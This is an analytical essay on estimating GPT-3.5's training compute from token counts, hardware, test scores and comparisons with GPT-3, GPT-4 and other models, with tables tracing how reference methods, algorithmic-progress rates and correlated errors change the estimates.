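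The Llama 2 curve may underestimate GPT-3.5's training compute, because Llama 2 came out 16 months later and Meta's methods may have been better by then. The curve underestimates the training compute of PaLM, another 2022 model, by a factor of three.

Comparing GPT-3.5 with models from the same period is safer than using an average rate of progress to correct for a difference in dates. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold per year. Over 16 months, that is a factor of 11, which would raise the estimate for GPT-3.5 from 8.6 × 10^23 to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A 175-billion-parameter model would need about 9 trillion tokens to use that much compute, far more than any laboratory is known to have used at the time. Ho and colleagues' full range is 1 to 50 times per year, so the correction could be anything from nothing to more than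 a hundredfold.

Even models from the same developer and period can differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. After accounting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used their compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. The researchers also estimated that Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, which makes phi-3-mini's position in the MMLU table less surprising.

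Mertens and colleagues found that compute and performance were much more closely connected among the best models of each period, where compute accounted for about 80% to 90% of performance. GPT-3.5 was among the strongest models of 2022, so its scores are probably a better guide to its training compute than phi-3-mini's scores are to the compute Microsoft used to train it. But the 80% to 90% figure comes from decomposing the performance of a few leading models, and doesn't mean that an estimate for any one model is accurate to within 10% or 20%.

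Imputation therefore measures effective compute, with the reference models' methods as the standard. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a pattern across about 100 public models that makes this precise: model families differ in how efficiently they turn training compute into capabilities, but the relation between those capabilities and test scores is the same for all of them. In that case:

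imputed compute = training compute × efficiency relative to the reference models

Researchers can use a test score to estimate only the product of training compute and the efficiency of the training methods. GPT-3.5's imputed 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP equals its training compute only if OpenAI's methods were as efficient as those behind Llama 2. The training compute was about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP if they were as efficient as PaLM's, and about 7.5 × 10^23 if they matched Chinchilla's. More tests would make the estimate of the product more precise but would not separate the two factors.

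Imputed values also can't serve as independent data in later studies of how compute affects scores, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out.

### Refinements since 2025

Ho and colleagues improved how the method combines tests. They give each AI model a single capability number and each test a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is a sigmoid of the slope times the difference between capability and difficulty. They fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. This lets them compare two models that have no tests in common, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

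They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. Researchers can solve the equation for compute. For example, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and that of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, at 1.40. With their average k of 0.168, a gap of 0.20 corresponds to a 3.3-fold difference in compute. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and both companies' methods were equally good, Claude 2 took about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama families they used to estimate it, and that variation alone gives a range of 4.0 × 10^24 to 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Any difference in b would add to the error.

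The same approach underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a running ranking of AI models. In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced a new statistical version of it, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the index now gives a 90% interval for each model's capability and is calculated without assumptions about compute. This makes it a better starting point for imputing compute, since it shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the scores themselves. Getting a compute figure from the index still requires choosing k and b.

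Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fit a curve near the top of the range of scores instead of through the middle. It estimates the score that only 2% of fine-tuned models exceed at each amount of pretraining compute. Reading the curve from score to compute gives a rough minimum for the pretraining compute a developer would probably have needed to reach that score, even with very good methods.

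Zhang and colleagues put the limit on MMLU-Pro scores at 56.3% for models trained with 10^24 FLOP. The Llama 3 paper reports 49.2% for gpt-3.5-turbo, so a developer using recent methods could match that score with less than 10^24 FLOP. This is weak evidence of how much compute OpenAI used in 2022, because most of the models in the study are newer.

Their work is more useful for choosing tests. Between 2024 and early 2025, the limits for four of the six tests, including MMLU-Pro, barely changed from period to period, while the limit for difficult mathematics kept rising. Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but well below it on mathematics and instruction following. Fine-tuning and release date therefore affect scores on knowledge tests less, which makes these tests the better choice for imputation.

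Two other methods estimate a model's parameter count from what it has memorised. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asks a model about 1,400 facts of varying obscurity, on the principle that a network needs a certain number of parameters to store each fact. For open models that Li left out of the calibration, the estimates were off by a median factor of 1.48. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates a lower bound on the parameter count from how well a model reproduces well-known texts.

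With a reliable parameter count, the number of tokens would be the only unknown left in the 6ND rule. But both methods require sending new queries to the model, which is no longer possible for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

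## What an effective compute of about 10^24 FLOP would mean

Test scores suggest that GPT-3.5 had an effective compute of roughly 10^24 FLOP, but that figure has no definite meaning without a reference method. The reference also needs a date, because methods keep improving.

### GPT-3 measured five ways

GPT-3 makes a good first example because OpenAI published its size and token count. If GPT-3's own methods are the reference, its effective compute equals its training compute, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

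Compute-optimal training is a more common reference. The question is then how cheaply OpenAI could have reached the same loss with the best split between parameters and text. The loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gives an answer in three steps:

1. Calculate GPT-3's loss. With the published coefficients, having only 175 billion parameters adds 0.061 to the unavoidable 1.69, and having only 300 billion tokens adds 0.251, for a total of 2.002.
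2. For any compute budget, find the split that gives the lowest loss.
3. Reduce the budget until that lowest loss has risen to 2.002.

The shortage of training text added four times as much to GPT-3's loss as its limited size did, so a much smaller model trained on four times as much text could match it. That model would have about 15 billion parameters and train on 1.17 trillion tokens, which takes 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute.

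But Besiroglu and colleagues corrected these coefficients. With the corrected values, the equivalent run has 41 billion parameters, 780 billion tokens and a training compute of 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the figure of 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP exaggerates GPT-3's inefficiency. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still prints the old coefficients alongside the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, although the run they imply here has 78 tokens per parameter. The rule has held up better than the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against various changes and confirmed its guidance.

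Both conversions adjust only how compute is split between model size and data. Measuring against a later reference also accounts for better network designs, text and training recipes. One forecaster's spreadsheet uses GPT-4's methods in 2023 as the standard and gives GPT-3 an efficiency of 0.07, which makes its effective compute about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That efficiency is a rough estimate, and another row of the spreadsheet has 0.04 for 2020, which would give about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A different forecaster estimated that by early 2024 OpenAI could have matched GPT-3 with 1/170 as many operations.

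| Reference method | Date of the methods | GPT-3's effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's own | 2020 | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Compute-optimal split, corrected formula | 2022 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Compute-optimal split, published formula | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4's methods, from the spreadsheet | 2023 | about 2 × 10^22 |
| OpenAI's methods, as a forecaster estimated them | early 2024 | about 2 × 10^21 |

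Suppose GPT-3.5 had an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP by GPT-4's methods. GPT-3 had 2 × 10^22 by the same methods, so the increase is about fiftyfold. It is easy to mix scales and compare GPT-3.5's 10^24 with the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI actually used for GPT-3, which makes the increase look only threefold.

### The same conversions for GPT-3.5

Suppose GPT-3.5 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it with 10^24 FLOP, enough for about 0.95 trillion tokens. Its effective compute then differs greatly depending on the reference. The figures in the table use the corrected loss formula unless marked otherwise.

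| Reference method | Effective compute of the hypothetical GPT-3.5 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's methods, from the spreadsheet | 3 × 10^23 |
| Compute-optimal split, published formula | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| Compute-optimal split, corrected formula | 8.8 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 scaled up by OpenAI's 2020 rule | about 2 × 10^24 |
| GPT-3 with more parameters but still 300 billion tokens | about 2 × 10^25 |

The last row assumes that a developer kept to 300 billion tokens and could lower the loss only by adding parameters. Matching a 175-billion-parameter model trained on three times as much text would then take about 12 trillion parameters, and the training run would use as much compute as GPT-4's. With the published coefficients, no number of parameters would be enough. The formula shouldn't be trusted this far outside the models it was fitted to, but the result is a reason to avoid the phrase "with GPT-3's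 methods", which could mean either of the last two rows.

If training used 2.578 × 10^24 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the same network would have seen about 2.46 trillion tokens. The published formula gives a compute-optimal equivalent of 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The corrected formula gives 2.6 × 10^24, almost the same as the estimated training compute, because 14 tokens per parameter is already close to the optimum.

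We can also work backwards from effective compute to actual compute. To have an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP on the corrected compute-optimal scale, a 175-billion-parameter model needs about 1.06 trillion tokens and only slightly more actual compute, 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the published formula, it needs 1.5 trillion tokens and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If GPT-4's methods are the reference and the spreadsheet's efficiency of 0.3 for 2022 is right, the model needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times its effective compute.

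### Greenblatt's comparison with GPT-4

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate starts from GPT-4 instead of GPT-3. It appears in a footnote to Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), an essay about how much better AI systems become with each tenfold increase in effective compute. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.)

Estimates put GPT-3.5's training compute around 10 times below GPT-4's, and GPT-3.5 cost about 20 times less per token when it came out. The lower price suggests a smaller model. A model with a tenth of GPT-4's parameters, trained on as much text, would take a tenth of the compute, so Greenblatt concludes that GPT-3.5 was probably close to that size. Such a model is smaller than the compute-optimal size for that much text, presumably because OpenAI wanted it to be cheap to run. A compute-optimal model could match it with somewhat less compute,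 so Greenblatt estimates that GPT-3.5 was 10 to 30 times behind GPT-4 in effective compute.

One way to arrive at "about 10^24 FLOP" is to divide the outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, by 30 and by 10, which gives a range of 0.7 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This effective compute is measured relative to compute-optimal training with GPT-4's methods.

The loss formula supports the size of Greenblatt's penalty. If GPT-4 were an ordinary dense model that split its compute optimally between parameters and training text, a model with a tenth of its parameters, trained on the same text, would have about 1/15 of its effective compute using the corrected coefficients, or 1/16 using the published ones. The factor of 15 puts GPT-3.5 at 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, near the middle of the range.

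The model that the argument describes is harder to believe. On the same assumptions, GPT-4 would have had about 460 billion parameters and trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, so GPT-3.5 would have had 46 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens. That many tokens is more than three times all the text DeepMind had collected when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, and 46 billion parameters conflicts with the davinci name. (A mixture-of-experts GPT-4 would change these numbers, but GPT-3.5 would still need as much text as GPT-4.) If GPT-3.5 instead had 175 billion parameters and took 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train, its split between parameters and tokens was close to optimal, so the penalty almost disappears and GPT-3.5 is only about 10 times behind GPT-4.

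The starting figure of 10 may not be new evidence either. Greenblatt doesn't name a source for it, but Epoch AI's figures for the two models differ by a factor of 8.1. If the 10 is 8.1 rounded up, the range is at least as uncertain as Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-3.5.

Converting the range back into operations performed also requires an assumption about how much OpenAI's methods improved between the two models. Some evidence suggests the improvement was modest. OpenAI described GPT-3.5 as a test of the system it used for GPT-4, and the vast majority of GPT-4's data ends in September 2021, three months after GPT-3.5's cutoff. The main known possible source of a large gain is GPT-4's reported mixture-of-experts design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain from such designs at about twofold, based on earlier studies.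 If GPT-3.5 was dense and lacked this gain, Greenblatt's range would correspond to 1.4 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of actual training compute.

### Which GPT-3.5 the price and the exams describe

Greenblatt attributes the low price to GPT-3.5's original release, but it was the price of gpt-3.5-turbo. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 per million prompt tokens and $60 per million output tokens for it. Gpt-3.5-turbo cost $2 per million tokens, which is 15 to 30 times less, while text-davinci-003 cost $20, which is only 1.5 to 3 times less. If price were proportional to size, text-davinci-003 would have between a third and two thirds as many parameters as GPT-4, so its price doesn't suggest a tenfold difference.

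The exam scores probably describe gpt-3.5-turbo or a close relative as well. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI says it ran GPT-3.5's exams on "a standard ChatGPT snapshot". By the time it published the report, OpenAI was running ChatGPT on gpt-3.5-turbo. But OpenAI doesn't date the snapshot, so it could be an earlier model.

The tenfold difference in compute, on the other hand, is usually an estimate for the 2022 models. Greenblatt's argument holds only if a single model took a tenth of GPT-4's compute, was priced at a twentieth as much and earned the exam scores, and there may be no such model. If gpt-3.5-turbo came from a separate pretraining run, as its tokenizer and width suggest, we can't infer anything from its price about how OpenAI trained text-davinci-003. The range of 0.7 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP may still be right for the 2022 models, but without the price it depends almost entirely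 on the estimate of tenfold less compute.

### One standard deviation per factor of ten

Greenblatt uses the comparison to estimate how many standard deviations of human ability a model gains from a tenfold increase in effective compute. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. On a normal distribution, the 84th percentile is one standard deviation above the average and the 98th is about two.

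Greenblatt converts each model's exam percentile into standard deviations from the average, then subtracts GPT-3.5's result from GPT-4's. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4 scored at about the 83rd percentile, or 0.95 standard deviations above the average, and GPT-3.5 at about the 40th, or 0.25 below it. The gap is 1.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt uses GPT-4's scores without image input because GPT-3.5 couldn't process images.

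| Exam | GPT-4 percentile | GPT-3.5 percentile | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics | 93rd and 89th | 87th and 70th | 0.5 |
| GRE, quantitative | 62nd | 25th | 1.0 |
| LSAT | 83rd | 40th | 1.2 |
| GRE, verbal | 96th | 63rd | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus BC | 43rd to 59th | 0 to 7th | 1.9 |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 90th | 10th | 2.6 |

The first five gaps in the table are Greenblatt's and average 1.2. The bar exam, which has the largest gap, is not on Greenblatt's list. Greenblatt rounds the overall gap to about one standard deviation and compares it with an increase of 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in effective compute. He concludes that a tenfold increase corresponds to about one standard deviation, "with big error bars".

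The next table shows how the result changes if GPT-3.5 was closer to GPT-4 or further behind.

| GPT-4's lead in effective compute | GPT-3.5's effective compute (FLOP) | Standard deviations per factor of ten, if the exam gap is 1.0 | If the exam gap is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 30 times | 7.0 × 10^23 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 60 times | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

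Increasing the lead twelvefold, from 5 to 60, changes the answer only by a factor of 2.5, because the calculation uses the logarithm of the lead. The choice of exam matters more. The gap on the bar exam is about five times the gap on the SAT, so using only the bar exam would give a very different rate from using only the SAT, however much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5.

Even a factor of 2.5 matters over a long extrapolation. Greenblatt's median guess is that the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research would bring six orders of magnitude of effective compute. The essay multiplies this by 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude to get 7.2. At the third column's rates for leads of 60 and 5, the result would be 3.4 or 8.6. But an error in GPT-3.5's compute wouldn't fully carry over to the result, because Greenblatt also relies on other comparisons. For example, OpenAI's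 reasoning models improved by about one standard deviation on programming and mathematics contests from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3, with roughly ten times more compute at each step.

### Do efficiency gains hold at every scale?

Effective compute treats better methods as a multiplier on the number of operations. Critics on forecasting forums object that many improvements help only with certain skills, only in small runs, or only while there is enough good data. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) illustrates the issue with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. If a new method moves the whole line sideways, it saves the same factor of compute at every scale, so a single multiplier describes it. If the method makes the line steeper, the saving grows with the size of the run, so any one multiplier is right at only one scale.

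Gundlach and colleagues found an improvement of the second kind when they trained small networks to compare the transformer, the design behind all the GPT models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, and attribute 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help more in larger runs. These are the move from LSTMs to transformers and the move from OpenAI's 2020 rule for splitting compute to the Chinchilla rule, the second of which contributed a factor of 3.7.

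The same study shows how much a rate of progress can depend on the reference algorithm. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but efficiency relative to dense transformers stays at about twofold, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how people may therefore mistake the growing benefit of one old invention for a steady supply of new ones.

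There is also evidence that many ordinary improvements carry over across model sizes. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with one that lacked most of the improvements made since 2017, and the modern one's advantage stayed about the same as the models grew. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analysed a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Contestants' improvements gave similar savings at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger gains for the smaller model. But the contest's founder doubts that some of the tricks would scale further, and GPT-3 is over 100 times larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

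All of this evidence comes from small runs. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that they extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also found that multiplying the separate gains from the changes they tested predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold saving. Multiplying published gains to estimate GPT-3.5's efficiency will therefore probably give too high a number.

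For GPT-3.5 the resulting error is limited, because GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are all transformers, so the largest scale-dependent gain cancels out. The gain from dividing compute better between model size and data doesn't cancel. By the corrected loss formula, a compute-optimal run could match GPT-3 with 1.6 times less compute, but at GPT-4's scale it would need nearly five times less than a run that followed the 2020 rule. A multiplier measured on GPT-3 would therefore be too low for a later model that still followed the old rule.

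### Do they hold for every skill?

Better data further complicates the meaning of effective compute, because it can improve one skill much more than another. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data accounts for most of the gains people credit to algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) tested this idea by training small models on every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

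Patel and Han's results for the Pile, a text collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers, show how much the choice of test matters. Models trained on it did much worse than models trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han suggest that this is because their tests are multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The ranking might well reverse on a programming test. GPT-3.5, which was also trained on code, easily beat PaLM at programming but not at reading, so its effective compute could be quite different for the two skills.

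Gundlach is less convinced that better text explains so much. For GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, he thinks a larger dataset and fewer repeats would have produced much of the saving without better text.

### How fast the reference moves

The faster methods improve, the more the reference date matters, and recent estimates of the pace differ widely. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year, including one from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Controlled experiments give lower figures. The last column below shows what 10^24 FLOP of training in early 2022 would be worth if the reference were methods from a year later.

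| Source | What it covers | Improvement per year | Effective compute a year later (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability | 60 times | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| Ho | Best guess for all training, with a range of 2 to 50 | 10 times | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Byrnes | Three collected estimates | 3 to 4 times | 2.5 × 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^23 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolation to 2023 scale, relative to LSTMs | 2.1 times | 4.8 × 10^23 |
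| Gundlach | Training contest with fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data together, in small runs | 1.57 times | 6.4 × 10^23 |

Some of these figures can be right at the same time because they measure different things. Small experiments miss gains that appear only at scale, and Patel and Han left out synthetic data and newly collected text. Estimates from released models include both, but they also include the effect of training on a stronger model's output. Ho notes that such training reduces the compute needed to copy a capability, but not the compute needed to reach a new one. It therefore matters less for GPT-3.5, which was among the strongest models of 2022, than for the small models that later matched it.

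A year's difference in the reference date could reduce GPT-3.5's effective compute by anything from a third to a factor of 60.

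## Combining the estimates and tracing their errors

Training compute is a better quantity to combine across methods than effective compute, because the number of operations OpenAI performed doesn't change with the reference date. For GPT-3.5, token counts suggest 3 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, chip counts and training time suggest roughly 6 × 10^23 to 2.6 × 10^24, and test scores suggest roughly 7.5 × 10^23 to 2.7 × 10^24. These ranges overlap, but they share some inputs, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

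### What "Speculative" means

Epoch AI defines each of its three confidence labels as a 90% interval, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Its *Changelog* dates this definition to June 2024.

| Label | 90% interval | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | The developer reported the details, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | within 10 times | One important detail is ambiguous |
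| Speculative | within 31 times | The analyst has only plausible ranges for the main inputs |

For example, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on one V100 GPU but didn't report the number format. The format could change the compute estimate by a factor of four, so Epoch AI labels the estimate "Likely".

A label describes the most uncertain of three values: compute, parameters and dataset size. GPT-3.5's record contains only a compute figure, so its "Speculative" label must refer to that figure. Dividing and multiplying 2.578 × 10^24 by 31 gives a range of 8 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The low end is about a quarter of GPT-3's compute, and the high end is almost four times the estimate for GPT-4. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 16% chance that GPT-3.5 used less compute than GPT-3, and the same chance that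 it used more than the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP estimated for GPT-4.

That is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI also labels GPT-4 "Speculative", yet both ends of its interval for that model are within a factor of 2.6 of the central figure. *Compute-intensive models* gives the same label to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with an estimate of 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP and an interval of 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25. Both intervals are narrow enough for "Confident", so the label seems to reflect the kind of evidence as much as the size of the likely error.

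A "Confident" label can also overstate an estimate's accuracy. Epoch AI gives this label to its doubtful figure of 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP for FLAN. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.54 × 10^23 FLOP for LaMDA, the model underlying FLAN. That figure is 3.7 times lower, which puts it outside the label's stated interval.

### Narrowing the range with other models

GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP is a reasonable lower bound for GPT-3.5's training compute. The bound is strict if OpenAI built GPT-3.5 on GPT-3. If OpenAI trained a new model, better methods could have brought the total lower, as they did for phi-3-mini in 2024, but no known model from early 2022 scored nearly as well as GPT-3.5 with so little compute. GPT-4's training compute is a natural upper bound, since GPT-3.5 was a test run for GPT-4 and OpenAI is unlikely to have used more compute on the test.

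Inflection AI's *Inflection-1* (2023), a memo about its own language model, suggests a tighter upper bound. It sorts models into two compute classes and puts GPT-3.5 in the lower one, for models trained with no more compute than PaLM (about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP). This would narrowly exclude Epoch AI's central figure, but the memo calls the placement "a reasonable guess". Inflection AI also had a reason to prefer the lower class, because it was advertising Inflection-1 as the best model in that class, and beating GPT-3.5 made that claim more impressive.

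The next table starts with the bell curve implied by the "Speculative" label, removes everything outside the bounds, and rescales what remains.

| Bounds | Median (FLOP) | 90% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^25 |
| GPT-3 and PaLM | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 to 2.3 × 10^24 |

Changing the upper bound from GPT-4's training compute to PaLM's lowers the median to 10^24 FLOP without any new evidence about GPT-3.5's chips, data or size. Anyone who believes GPT-3.5 took more compute than GPT-3 and less than PaLM will get an estimate of about 10^24 FLOP almost automatically, so that belief needs better support than Inflection AI's guess.

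### A worked combination

Another approach is to estimate the total separately for each of the three possible training histories and then weight the estimates by probability. The probabilities and ranges below are illustrative and are the author's own.

| Training history | Probability | 90% range for the total (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning of GPT-3 | 5% | 3.15 × 10^23 to 3.4 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
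| Continued pretraining of GPT-3 | 30% | 4 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Training from scratch | 65% | 3 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

At 175 billion parameters, the range for continued pretraining corresponds to about 80 billion to 2.6 trillion new tokens. The range for training from scratch runs from slightly less text than GPT-3 used to about 4.8 trillion tokens, twice what DeepMind had collected.

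Each range becomes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For training from scratch, the logarithms of the two ends are 23.48 and 24.70, so the curve is centred on 24.09, which is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. Half the width of this range is 0.61, so the standard deviation is 0.61 / 1.645 = 0.37 orders of magnitude. The same calculation gives 0.27 for continued pretraining. (That curve leaves about a 2% chance of a total below GPT-3's own, which is impossible for a model built on GPT-3, but the effect on the result is negligible.)

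The combined median is the total that GPT-3.5 is equally likely to be above or below. At 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the chance of being below is 100% for light fine-tuning, 50% for continued pretraining and 45% for training from scratch:

0.05 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.49

The median is therefore just above 1.1 × 10^24. Repeating this for 5% and 95% gives a 90% interval of 3.2 × 10^23 to 4.3 × 10^24. The true total has about a 59% chance of being within a factor of two of 10^24 and about a 15% chance of exceeding Epoch AI's figure.

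The next table changes the assumptions.

| Light fine-tuning / continued / from scratch | Median (FLOP) | 90% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 30% / 65% | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 20% / 50% / 30% | 9.1 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 0% / 10% / 90% | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 to 4.8 × 10^24 |
| 5% / 30% / 65%, with the from-scratch range centred on Epoch AI's figure | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 to 8.7 × 10^24 |

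Large changes in the probabilities of continued pretraining and training from scratch barely move the median, because the two lead to similar totals. Raising the from-scratch range to Epoch AI's figure moves the median more. Better evidence about the number of tokens or the cluster would therefore improve the estimate much more than finding out whether OpenAI reused GPT-3.

### Why the methods are not independent

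Token counts, hardware and test scores do not give three fully separate measurements, and averaging them improves accuracy less when their errors are more correlated. Suppose each method is accurate to within a factor of 4, with 90% confidence. If the errors are independent, the average on a logarithmic scale is accurate to within a factor of 2.2. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the average is accurate only to within a factor of 3.6, which is little better than using one method. The standard deviation of the average is the standard deviation of one method times √((1 + 2r)/3), where r is the correlation between each pair of errors.

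For GPT-3.5, the main shared input is the GPT-4 estimate, which comes from leaks about chips and training time. Greenblatt's comparison divides GPT-4's estimated compute by 10 to 30. The hardware calculation uses the type of chip and the largest plausible cluster from accounts of GPT-4. An error in those accounts would push both results in the same direction.

Epoch AI's figure for GPT-3.5 may depend directly on its estimate for GPT-4. The midpoint between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale is √(3.14 × 10^23 × 2.1 × 10^25), or 2.57 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within 0.5% of Epoch AI's 2.578 × 10^24. The match could be a coincidence, and the entry also lists A100 chips, but Epoch AI did use such a midpoint for another model, Grok-1.5. If it did the same here, the figure reflects only that GPT-3.5 came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and doubling the GPT-4 estimate would raise it by 41%.

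Evidence that seems independent of GPT-4 can also depend on estimates of its compute. Inflection-1 could be a useful reference model for estimating compute from scores, since it scored 72.7% on MMLU, above GPT-3.5's 70.0%, but its compute is known only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Inflection AI said that Inflection-1 used about 4% of GPT-4's training compute. That would be 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but outsiders don't know what total Inflection AI had in mind.

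A later statement suggests that Inflection had a higher figure for GPT-4 in mind. The company said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4. But it had already reported about 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, a weaker model. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, and so records 10^25 FLOP for it. If that assumption and the 40% are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about a fifth more than Epoch AI's central estimate but well inside its interval.

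Comparisons with PaLM and Chinchilla are the most independent evidence, because Google and DeepMind published those models' sizes and token counts. The comparisons still require an assumption about how efficient OpenAI's methods were, but that assumption doesn't come from the GPT-4 leaks.

### From GPT-3.5 to Grok-1 and Grok-1.5

Once a figure is in a database, later estimates can build on it. For example, Epoch AI had to infer the training compute of Grok-1, a 2023 model from xAI, from comparisons with other models. xAI published the model, a mixture of experts with 314 billion parameters, about a quarter of them active for each token. According to the Vector Institute's *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, the company said that training took two months but gave no details of the data or hardware.

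*Compute-intensive models* estimates Grok-1's training compute at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, using GPT-3.5, at about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, as one reference point. It also notes that PaLM 2, Claude 2 and GPT-4 outperform Grok-1, and infers that they took more compute. That inference is fairly weak, since better methods can also produce a better model.

Epoch AI labels the Grok-1 estimate "Likely" but the GPT-3.5 figure "Speculative". The higher confidence in the Grok-1 estimate could be justified if the other comparisons narrow its range, but the GPT-3.5 figure is too uncertain to do that.

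The same record lists a dataset of 6.2 trillion tokens for Grok-1, with a note that refers readers to the compute reasoning. Six operations times 78 billion active parameters times 6.2 trillion tokens is 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, exactly the recorded compute. Epoch AI probably calculated the token count from the compute. Applying the 6ND rule to the record would then return the original estimate, which a reader might mistake for confirmation.

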